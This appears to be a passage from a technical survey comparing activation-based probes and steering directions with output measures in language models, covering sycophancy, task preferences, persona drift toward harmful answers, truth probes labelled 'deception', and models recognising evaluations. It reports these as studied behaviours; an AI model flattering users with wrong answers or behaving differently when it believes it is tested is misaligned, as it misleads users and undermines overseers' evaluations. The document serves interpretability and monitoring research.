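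In the worked example, Σu is u plus 20 times the direction of the shared factor. The correlation between the log-odds and the projection on v is 0.90, while the cosine between u and v is 0.25. Projecting on the shared factor alone would also give a correlation of 0.90, so the procedure has mostly found that factor. A unit step along v at the last layer changes the log-odds by 0.25, compared with 1 for a unit step along u.

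The same argument holds at any layer if Σu is replaced by c, the vector of covariances between each entry of h and the log-odds. If h and the log-odds are jointly normal, the difference in means points along c, and the projection of h onto it has a covariance with the log-odds proportional to the squared length of c. Even without normality, the high group's average projection on v̂ exceeds the low group's by exactly the length of v in the texts that produced the direction. Testing on new prompts removes the part of this gap that comes from overfitting, but the rest remains as long as the new prompts come from the same mix and so have the same covariances.

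Epifantsev and colleagues' refusal direction is of this kind, so it was likely to show some agreement with refusal on similar prompts. A direction built from harmful and harmless prompts is less affected by this problem because the labels come from the input, although Wang and colleagues' filtering by refusal score brings part of it back. In all these cases, the size of the correlation is still informative, and so is whether it holds on a different kind of prompt, where the covariances may have changed.

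Training a probe on the same labels does not avoid the problem. Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them, is Σ_W⁻¹v, where Σ_W is the covariance within the groups. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that multiplying this discriminant by the full covariance Σ gives a multiple of the difference in means. Brain researchers use the same multiplication to interpret their decoders. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often gives weight to places with no relevant signal in order to cancel correlated noise. If the labels come from last-layer log-odds, v is a multiple of Σu, so the discriminant is a multiple of u. The probe has then recovered the unembedding rows, and its score duplicates the output measure.

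When the labels describe the text, probes and differences in means give different directions for the same reason. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions between the two in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using true and false answers and positive and negative reviews. With side effects on unrelated text held equal, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference in means as those that detected best in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

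## Correlations reported across prompts, choices and stories

Published correlations between activations and behaviour range from 0.18 to 0.999, and this range reflects differences in method as much as differences between models. Few studies correlate a log probability directly with a projection onto an activation direction. The others use sampled choices, a judge's score or distances between pairs of items, and several fit their direction to the same output it is meant to predict.

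### Answers forced into a single token

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of logits with a projection. The researchers had Google's Gemma-2-9B-it choose 1, 2 or 3 and told it that each number was worth that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Each gave the intensity as one of ten numbers or one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", for a total of 36 prompts. At each site in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, the researchers subtracted the mean activation for pain from the mean for pleasure and projected every prompt's activation onto the difference. They correlated the projection with the logits for 2 and for 3 and kept the stronger correlation.

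At the last token of the prompt, the best Pearson correlation was between 0.69 and 0.86, depending on whether the activations came from the residual stream or the output of an attention or feed-forward block. Searching the last five tokens raised the best correlation to about 0.985, at the second-to-last token in layers 12 and 13.

The correlation of 0.985 is the strongest of 640 (16 layers, 5 tokens, 4 kinds of activation and 2 logits), all calculated on the same prompts that produced the direction. With 36 prompts, the strongest of 640 correlations between unrelated numbers would rarely exceed 0.6, so the search alone can't explain 0.985. The figure probably reflects the difference between pain prompts and pleasure prompts. A linear probe separated the two perfectly even in the earliest layers, so any logit that differed clearly between them would correlate strongly with the projection,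 even if the intensity of the pain or pleasure had no effect on that logit.

The output measure is also a problem because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Bianco and Shiller computed the log-odds of 2 against 3, but only for their steering experiments. A step of length 200 along the pleasure direction, at the last token of layer 15, raised the log-odds by 0.94. A step of the same length along the difference between the two digits' unembedding rows raised them by 49.8. At layer 13, a large step towards pleasure lowered the log-odds. The steering took place one token later than the strongest correlation, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the correlation was a poor predictor of a step's effect.

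Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, allows a better output measure. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The main dataset has 509 conversations. Each ends with a school science question and a wrong answer that the user favours, after several turns in which the user expresses doubt or describes a personal stake. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko appended "the answer is:" and computed

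log( P(correct answer) / P(user's answer) )

In one conversation, the user mentioned a grandmother who had lost her village to a tsunami. The value fell from 5.4 to −2.4 at the sentence where the model cited this as a reason to agree.

Duszenko then predicted the log ratio from the activation at each sentence's last token, in a layer from the last quarter of the network. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear regression explained 46 percent of the variance and a neural network explained 74 percent. The corresponding figures were 28 and 48 percent in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 21 and 54 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 14 and 58 percent in Falcon-H1R-7B. These figures correspond to correlations of at least 0.37 to 0.68 for the linear regressions and 0.69 to 0.86 for the neural networks.

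A likely reason for the gap is that the correct letter changes between questions, from A to C for example, so the relevant difference between unembedding rows changes too. A linear regression needs a single direction for "correct against suggested" that works for any pair of letters, while a neural network can combine information about the letters with information about which one is right. Another possible reason is that sentences from one conversation appear in both the training and test sets, which would let a flexible model do well partly by recognising the question.

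It is unclear how much of the variance in the log ratio the text alone could explain, because Duszenko did not run a text baseline to compare with the 74 percent explained in Llama. Duszenko did compare activations with text on a related task, which was to detect the sentences that commit a model to the wrong answer. A sentence counts if the model reaches the correct answer much more often when it continues from just before the sentence than from just after it. With the threshold at 20 percentage points, a probe on the Llama model's activations reached 92 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 77 percent for a classifier that used only word frequencies. Both reached about 74 percent in the larger Qwen model, and in Falcon the word-frequency classifier did better, with 76 percent against 67 percent.

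Falcon mixes attention with another type of layer that keeps an internal memory, and Duszenko suggests that the missing information is stored there. The layer results don't settle this, because Duszenko selects layer 34 as Falcon's best in one part of the paper, with 79 percent accuracy at telling the two kinds of committing sentence apart, but reports chance performance at the same layer in another part.

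Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, also computed their output measure from probabilities, but for the model's judgement of a text. They stopped a short story after each sentence and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy, sad or frightening it was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. The output measure was the expected digit divided by ten. For the geometric measure, they ran the model on the story without the question and read the activation at the last token, in layer 9 of 32. They fitted linear probes on 2,500 stories, adjusted the probes' scale with a monotone curve and tested them on 500 other stories.

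The root mean square error was 0.09 for both six emotions and six genres, and 0.11 for six unrelated concepts such as animals and magic. Converting this error to a correlation requires the standard deviation of the ratings. With an error of 0.09, the probe would explain 91 percent of the variance if the standard deviation were 0.30, but only 44 percent if it were 0.12.

Unlike a probe on the activation just before the answer, this probe reads an early layer before the model has seen the question, so the last-layer identity between log-odds and projections can't produce the agreement. But a story about a boy who falls into a dark hole contains many words that suggest fear, and a probe could predict the ratings from those words. The error is nearly equal for unrelated concepts, which is consistent with the probe picking up the story's content in general. A text-only baseline like Duszenko's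 would help test this.

### Sampled choices and judged answers

Task preferences have no single token that expresses them, so researchers infer them from many choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed two models pairs of tasks and let them pick which one to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices they fitted a utility μ for each task, such that

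P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1 means that the model chooses A about 84 percent of the time.

The activations came from different prompts, in which the researchers gave the model one task at a time and read the residual stream at the token that marks the end of the user's message. A linear probe then used these activations to predict utilities measured in a separate run, for tasks it had not trained on. The Pearson correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers held out each of 14 topics in turn and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87, respectively.

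An earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives nearly the same values for Gemma, 0.86 and 0.82, with 10,000 training tasks and 12 topics. Output-based utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about √0.94, or 0.97. At a correlation of 0.86, the probe picked the preferred task in 77 percent of pairs.

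Much of this signal could come from the task's topic, since the model favours mathematics and fiction and avoids harmful requests. The forum report compares three sources of activations on held-out topics. The instruction-tuned Gemma gave 0.82, the same model before instruction tuning gave 0.63, and a small text encoder, a separate program that turns text into a list of numbers, gave 0.35. When Gilg and colleagues replaced the small encoder with one of 8 billion parameters, their probes still did better in both models, by a wider margin on held-out topics. However, the new encoder separated harmful from harmless tasks better than the probe did at the end of the user's message. The result for the untuned model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction measures an assistant's preferences, because that model had not yet learned to be an assistant.

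Steering had a much larger effect in the paper than in the earlier forum report. In the forum report, it changed the probability of a choice by about 17 percent, on 300 pairs where the model had no strong preference. For the paper, the researchers used 150 new pairs, adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's at layer 23. At a strength of 6 percent of the average activation length, the model picked the favoured task in about 99 percent of the trials it answered. With the signs reversed, the figure was about 1 percent. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths to display after seeing the results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on that choice.

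The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference between the versions. The forum report used the direction from layer 31, but in the later experiments the effect was concentrated in layers 17 to 26. The probe's predictions generalised best at layer 32, so a researcher who chose the layer by its correlation would have missed most of the causal effect. In Qwen, the same methods produced no comparable steering effect, although the correlation was higher than in Gemma.

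A judge's score is a less direct measure of output probabilities than the probability of the next token. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, usually at a middle layer. The axis is the mean activation for the models' default behaviour minus the mean for answers that a judge model considered fully in character. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual assistant persona.

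Next they ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The projections stayed near their usual range in coding and writing conversations but fell much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. A regression on a text encoding of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the projection of the model's next answer, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from its previous answer.

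These long conversations show drift only in the geometric measure. Lu and colleagues tested how that measure relates to harmful behaviour in a separate two-turn experiment. In the first turn, the model received one of 275 role prompts and one of 10 harmless questions, for 2,750 combinations. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second with a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so a straight line would account for 15 to 27 percent of the variance.

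A straight line describes this relation poorly, however. Models close to the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it sometimes did. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A low projection therefore indicates that the model has left its usual persona, but the rate of harmful answers also depends on which persona replaced it. The role prompt also remains in the conversation during the second turn and can influence the answer directly.

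### Distances between pairs of items

Some studies compute the distances between pairs of items in the model's activations and in its answers, then correlate the two sets of distances. This method doesn't use a direction, and it tests more broadly whether items that are similar in the activations are also similar in the output.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, along with others about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations and the probabilities of the possible answers over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth curve through each set of averages and measured the distance between every pair of points along the activation curve and along the probability curve.

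The two distances correlated at 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months, and 0.999 for both letters and ages. When the researchers measured the activations in a straight line instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for days, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Days and months form a loop, while letters and ages form a sequence.

The correlations near 1 are not very surprising, because distances along a curve add up. On both curves, the distance from D to H is the sum of the steps D–E, E–F, F–G and G–H. If both curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order with fairly even steps, both distances grow with the number of letters in between, so their correlation has to be close to 1. The comparison with straight lines is more informative, because it shows that a single direction through the activations can misrepresent a concept with many values, such as age. This is less of a concern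 for a state with only two values, such as refusing or complying.

Bigelow and colleagues also compared distances between their story concepts. They took the sentences with the most extreme ratings for each concept, reduced the ratings and the activations to a few dimensions each, and measured the distances between the concepts' centres in both spaces. The two sets of distances had correlations of 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for unrelated concepts. Each correlation is based on only 15 pairs, drawn from six concepts. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.77 to 0.97 for emotions and 0.31 to 0.90 for unrelated concepts. These intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether the correlation is really higher for emotions. Because the sentences were selected by their ratings, the output measure also helped to determine the centres in activation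 space.

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, covering eight instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and 5,000 common English nouns. In a forced-choice task, the model picked the two of 16 candidates most closely related to a given word. In free association, it named five words it associated with the given word. Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if they led to similar choices. The geometric measure was the cosine between the nouns' activations after subtracting the average over all nouns.

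Across 500,000 pairs of nouns, the average correlation with the activations was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The gap comes from which answers were possible. Forced choice presented every noun with every other noun exactly once, so the results for any two nouns are comparable. In free association, the model could answer with any word, so two related nouns might share few answers by chance. The number of answers doesn't explain the gap, since the design specified 626 associations per noun in forced choice and 630 in free association.

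Similarities between words in FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, correlated at 0.20 with those in the models' activations. This was slightly higher than the figure for the models' own free associations, but lower than the 0.43 for their choices. The average similarity in the other seven models' activations correlated at 0.74, so a model's activations resembled those of other models more than they resembled its own choices. In a regression tested on held-out nouns, the other models and two older word representations explained 56.9 percent of the variance. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7 percent, which shows that most of the information in the choices was common to language models in general.

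### The studies side by side

| Study | Models | Behaviour | Output measure | Geometric measure and reading position | Unit and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianco and Shiller | Gemma-2-9B-it | Choosing a digit linked to pain or pleasure | Logit of one digit | Projection on a difference in means; last five tokens, first 16 layers | Prompt; 36 from the templates | r = 0.69–0.86 at the last token, 0.985 at the best site |
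| Duszenko | Four reasoning models, 1.5–8 billion parameters | Agreeing with a wrong answer | Log ratio of correct to suggested answer | Regression on activations; end of sentence, late layer | Sentence; 509 conversations in the main dataset | R² = 0.14–0.46 linear, 0.48–0.74 nonlinear |
| Bigelow and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rating a story | Expected digit | Linear probe; end of the story so far, layer 9 | Sentence; 500 test stories | Error of 0.09–0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
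| Gilg and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-3.5-122B | Preferring a task | Utility fitted to sampled choices | Linear probe; end of the user's message | Task; 6,000 in the pool | r = 0.87 and 0.94; on new topics 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Lu and colleagues | Three models, 27–70 billion parameters | Answering harmful questions | Rate according to a judge model | Projection on the Assistant Axis; average over the previous answer | First turn; 2,750 | r = 0.39–0.52 in size |
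| Wurgaft and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Naming a day, month, letter or age | Distance between answer probabilities | Distance between average activations; layer 28 | Pair of points on the fitted curves | r = 0.36–0.89 straight, 0.89–0.999 along a curve |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Eight models, 7–14 billion parameters | Associating words | Similarity of sampled choices | Cosine between activations for two nouns; average over layers | Pair of nouns; 500,000 | r = 0.43 forced choice, 0.18 free association |

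The correlations in the results column can't be ranked against each other because they are computed over different units. The 0.87 for task preferences measures how well a probe orders individual tasks, while the 0.999 for letters is computed from distances between averages. Averaging usually raises a correlation because it removes noise from both measures.

### What makes the correlations larger or smaller

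The effect of constraining the answers is the clearest, because Schiekiera and colleagues compared forced choice with free association in the same models and nouns. The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, at about 0.30, and smaller for plants, animals and food, at about 0.13. This suggests that a low correlation with open answers is often a measurement problem. The activations may contain the relevant information even when a few hundred free answers are too scattered to show it.

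The range of prompts matters at least as much. Suppose a projection and a utility have a correlation of 0.87, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. If a researcher keeps only tasks from the middle, so that the projections have half their original spread, the correlation falls to about 0.66. Gilg and colleagues' tasks range from harmful requests, which the models avoid, to mathematics, which they favour, so the correlation among ordinary requests is probably weaker.

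Nonlinear readouts gave higher values wherever researchers tried them. They are useful for predicting the output, but their advantage weakens the case for measuring the behaviour with a single direction. In Falcon, a neural network explained four times as much variance in the sycophancy measure as a linear regression did. The activations evidently contained the information, but a single projection would have missed most of it.

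The text around a word can change both the size of the correlation and the layer where it is highest. When Schiekiera and colleagues read a noun's activation inside a question about its meaning or inside the task instructions, the correlation with forced choice peaked about 30 percent of the way through the network. When they averaged the noun's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the peak moved to about 72 percent, and the average correlation over all layers was 0.35, down from 0.46 with the task instructions.

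### Directions fitted to the output

In the task-preference, sycophancy and story studies, the probe was trained to predict the output, so it is not an independent measure of that output. The regression searches thousands of dimensions for the combination that best predicts the utility, log ratio or rating. A high correlation on new examples then shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the output, but not that the model has a single internal quantity for the behaviour or that the researchers have found it. Gilg and colleagues make the same point about their own result, because several orthogonal probes predicted the preferences on similar tasks.

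A researcher can at least remove the most direct overlap with the output. For *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the models chose between the letters J and P in strategic games. Before steering along a direction d, the experimenters computed the difference ℓ between the two letters' unembedding rows, adjusted for the final rescaling, and used

d⊥ = d − (d · ℓ̂) ℓ̂

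scaled to length one. A step along d⊥ can't simply write the answer letter. The same subtraction would be useful before a correlation, although projections on directions at right angles can still correlate.

A direction from an unrelated source is a stronger safeguard. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model wrote about them, rather than from its preferences, and found that the directions correlated with those preferences (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Hong repeated the first part of the work in Llama 3.1 8B and also found a correlation (*Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, 2026).

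Experimenters can also test a fitted probe fairly by changing the model's preferences after the fit. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often the model chose each task. For tasks about the named subject, the correlation was about 0.95. The forum report gives the same value for those tasks but 0.65 for all tasks, most of which were unrelated to the subject. Keeping the task fixed rules out its topic as an explanation, but the probe could still be reacting to the text of the added sentence.

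Personas were a harder test for the probe, which was trained only on the default assistant. When the researchers told Gemma to play a sadist, its utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's scores on the sadist's activations correlated at 0.24 with the sadist's utilities. This is a better prediction than the assistant's own utilities give, but it accounts for only 6 percent of the variance. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which used activations from a different token, the corresponding correlation for a sadist of the same name was −0.16.

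The same sadist persona reversed the probe's ranking of harmful and harmless answers. Harmless answers scored on average 4.52 points higher than harmful ones with the default assistant, but 1.15 points lower with the sadist. A probe on the large text encoder, given the same conversations, ranked harmless answers higher in both cases. The reversal appeared only in Gemma at the end of the answer. The gap shrank but did not change sign at the end of the user's message in Gemma, or at either position in Qwen.

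## Tests in which the two measures disagree

When a probe and an output measure of sycophancy or task preference disagree, there is usually no independent way to tell which is right. Factual and logical questions have known answers, so they allow a fairer test. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews several studies in which probes recovered information missing from the next-token predictions, including the right answer to questions the model got wrong. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites similar work by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in which the activations tracked whether a statement was true even when the output was overconfident in a falsehood.

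### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Some researchers compared this mismatch to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for more ordinary explanations. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions cut down to one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false factual claims (CREAK). The output measure was the probability of each of the two answers, rescaled to sum to one. For the probe, they ran the model on a question and an answer together and trained a logistic regression on the last layer's activation to predict whether the answer was right. The last-layer identity between log-odds and projections doesn't apply to this probe because the text already includes the answer.

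"Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?" (Liu et al., 2023) sorts the disagreements into three classes. In confabulation, the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. For example, the output might give the wrong answer a probability of 0.95 while the probe gives the right one 0.52. The probe then counts as correct, although it barely favours the right answer. In deception, the probe is confidently right and the output is confidently wrong. The term is kept for consistency with earlier work and does not imply that the models intended to deceive. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some kinds of question and the output on others.

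The probe was more accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its lead ranged from less than one percentage point for GPT-J on BoolQ to more than 20 for GPT-J on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely gave confident but contradictory answers. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

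A weighted average of the output and probe probabilities beat the probe alone in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy was 84.1 percent for the output, 88.6 percent for the probe and 90.5 percent for the average. The output therefore contained some information that the linear probe did not capture. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the activations contain the truth and the output only hides it.

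The comparison also favoured the probe, because only the probe was trained on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on it. The output was 51.1 percent accurate for GPT2-XL and 50.4 percent for GPT-J, about what a model would score on a balanced set by giving the same answer every time. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and suspected that a better one would change the CREAK results substantially.

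### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on 600 logical proofs, made by writing 30 patterns of proof in each of 20 subject areas. The model received each proof's premises twice, once with the valid conclusion and once with a conclusion that a single change had made invalid, such as swapping which of two software components had been built and which had been tested. It had to answer YES or NO. It answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was 50 percent.

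A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 of the 30 proof patterns and tested it on the other, so it could not succeed by recognising a pattern from its training data. A score based on the words shared between premises and conclusion reached only 0.759.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the activations and the output disappears when log-odds replace the written answer. With no training, the log-odds of YES against NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. They were usually higher for valid conclusions, but they were positive for both kinds, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so a model that picks the more probable token would answer YES to both.

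Moving the threshold recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers fitted the threshold on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, which raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The fitted threshold was 2.93 in log-odds, so the rule counts a conclusion as valid only if the odds in favour of YES exceed about 19 to 1. Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

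Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The mean log-odds fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9 percent. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly shifted the log-odds downwards and did little to improve the model's ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The wording of the question shifts the log-odds too. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful answer words, accuracy tended to be lower when the mean log-odds was more standard deviations from zero (Spearman correlation −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the log-odds ranked the items. The mean was already 2.6 standard deviations from zero in the version of the 0.6B model without instruction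 tuning, so training on human preferences doesn't explain the offset.

The correlation between the probe and the output thus depends almost entirely on which output measure is used. It is undefined for the written answers, because they never vary, but should be substantial for the log-odds. The average valid and invalid conclusions are 2.28 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction and 1.72 apart in log-odds. This shared separation would give the two scores a Pearson correlation of about 0.49 even if they were unrelated within each group.

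### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about a property such as validity. One can tell these reasons apart by computing the AUCs of the log-odds and the probe against the true labels.

| Regime | AUC of log-odds | AUC of probe | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
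| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Equally low | Neither |

"Concealed" here means that the direction that determines the answer does not contain the information, and does not imply an intention to hide it. "Absent" means that a linear probe finds nothing beyond what the log-odds already contain, though the information could still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

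The YES-only model is mainly miscalibrated, with a smaller concealed part corresponding to the gap between 0.887 and 0.964. As an example of an absent case, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. On paths of four to six steps, Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time, and the AUCs were 0.538 for the log-odds and 0.581 for the probe. On paths of two or three steps, they were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe evidently doesn't score high on every task, and on the short paths it detected information mostly missing from the log-odds.

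The output can also be reversed, which is a case outside the three regimes. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its log-odds had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so they ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but backwards. A validity probe would correlate strongly and negatively with these log-odds, and changing the threshold could not correct the answers.

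The gap between the probe and the log-odds was much smaller in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of log-odds | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the differences in the two larger models only just exclude zero. Part of the change might come from the probe's reading position, which was the answer token in the smallest model and the last token of the prompt in the others. Free answers became less accurate between 4B and 8B because 113 of the 8B model's 1,200 answers contained neither YES nor NO. Someone comparing the probe with free answers alone would conclude that the gap had widened again.

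In the 4B model, the direction that sets the log-odds and the probe's direction both separate the two classes by 3.74 standard deviations. Yet the cosine between the log-odds direction and the difference in means is only about 0.26. Two directions can therefore measure the same property about equally well and still be far from parallel, as the covariance formula predicts.

The small remaining gap between the two measures has some practical value. Qwen3-4B answered 82 items wrongly, and a probe trained on other proof patterns got 63.4 percent of them right. Across all items, the probe scored 95.0 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for the model's answers.

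The probe detects more than validity, however. When the researchers removed the premises, making the logic impossible to check, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817. Many of the altered conclusions were less plausible as sentences. On conclusions that kept the same words but swapped their roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the one with premises reached 0.915. The evidence for an internal check of the logic comes mostly from these items, and there are few of them. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and all the problems were artificial and in English.

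### Why common misconceptions separate the measures

A new threshold works only if the log-odds rank the answers correctly. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the ranking is wrong. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with right and wrong answers. They supplied the answers instead of having the model write them, read the residual stream at the last token and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct.

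The study compared this probe with three output methods. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its next-token probabilities. For semantic entropy, the model writes five answers and a second model groups those with the same meaning. The score is higher if the answers fall into many groups. Across four models, the output methods had AUCs from 0.44 to 0.64, and the probes had AUCs from 0.80 to 0.94.

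The gap almost vanished on ordinary questions. The researchers compared P(True) in Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a simple geometric measure, based on the activation's distance from the average correct and average incorrect answer:

| Question set | AUC of P(True) | AUC of geometric measure |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
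| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 |

Misconceptions cause the two measures to disagree because models learn them from human text and repeat them with confidence. On ordinary questions, confidence and correctness usually go together. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 0.6 when asked about Canberra. The output measure accurately describes what the model would say, but it ranks the wrong answer above the right one, and no threshold can change that order. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, because a model that repeats a misconception five times out of five looks certain. In the experiment, semantic entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones (0.115 against 0.060), and its AUC was 0.58.

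Of the three regimes, the TruthfulQA results look like concealment, since the probe has a high AUC and P(True) has one near 0.5. But TruthfulQA consists of questions chosen because they tend to elicit confident errors. This selection directly lowers the scores of output methods but not those of probes, so a large gap was likely from the start. The probe was also trained on correctness labels, so it may have learned what human misconceptions have in common rather than a belief that the model holds and fails to express.

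The results on transfer make that reading more plausible. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three other question sets. They scored below 0.5 on HaluEval, a set of passages with true and invented answers, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98 or higher. Training on several sets raised the average on unfamiliar ones to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, since it gave an AUC of only 0.54. The probe also still worked when they added phrases such as "To be precise" before the answers, but this test did not change the wording of the answers themselves.

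The geometric measure also performed worse on answers the model produced itself, which are the ones a monitor would have to work on. On CommonsenseQA, its AUC was 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for the answers Qwen2-7B chose.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but there is no simple answer key for whether it treats a prompt as one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares activations with what models write about being tested, using six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families.

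The direction was the difference in mean activations between the two prompts in 16 pairs, one presenting the task as coming from a real user and the other as part of an evaluation. The researchers then projected the last token of new prompts onto this direction. The new prompts came from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The projection separated the two sources with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. But the result depends heavily on the layer. In several Olmo layers the AUC was below 0.5, and in Nemotron the last token was informative only in the first few layers.

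The output measure was a judge's score rather than a probability. Each model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored how clearly the text showed awareness of being tested. A score of 0 meant no sign of awareness, 1 a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 explicit awareness, and 3 that the model adapted its answer because of that awareness. GPT-5.4 was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt.

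Across all layers and models, the Spearman correlation between the projection and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, the best layer did no better than random directions. The other two did slightly better: Qwen3-32B reached 0.188 (0.134 for random directions) and Olmo3-7B reached 0.159 (0.124 for random directions). Reading the activation at the end of the answer, after the text the judge scored, didn't strengthen the correlation.

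### How zeros limit a correlation

The judge gave a score of 0 to at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. This is a floor effect, in which most cases have the lowest possible value and the measure cannot distinguish between them. Because the projection gives every prompt a different value while nearly all the judge's scores are tied, even a perfect relationship between the two can't produce a correlation of 1.

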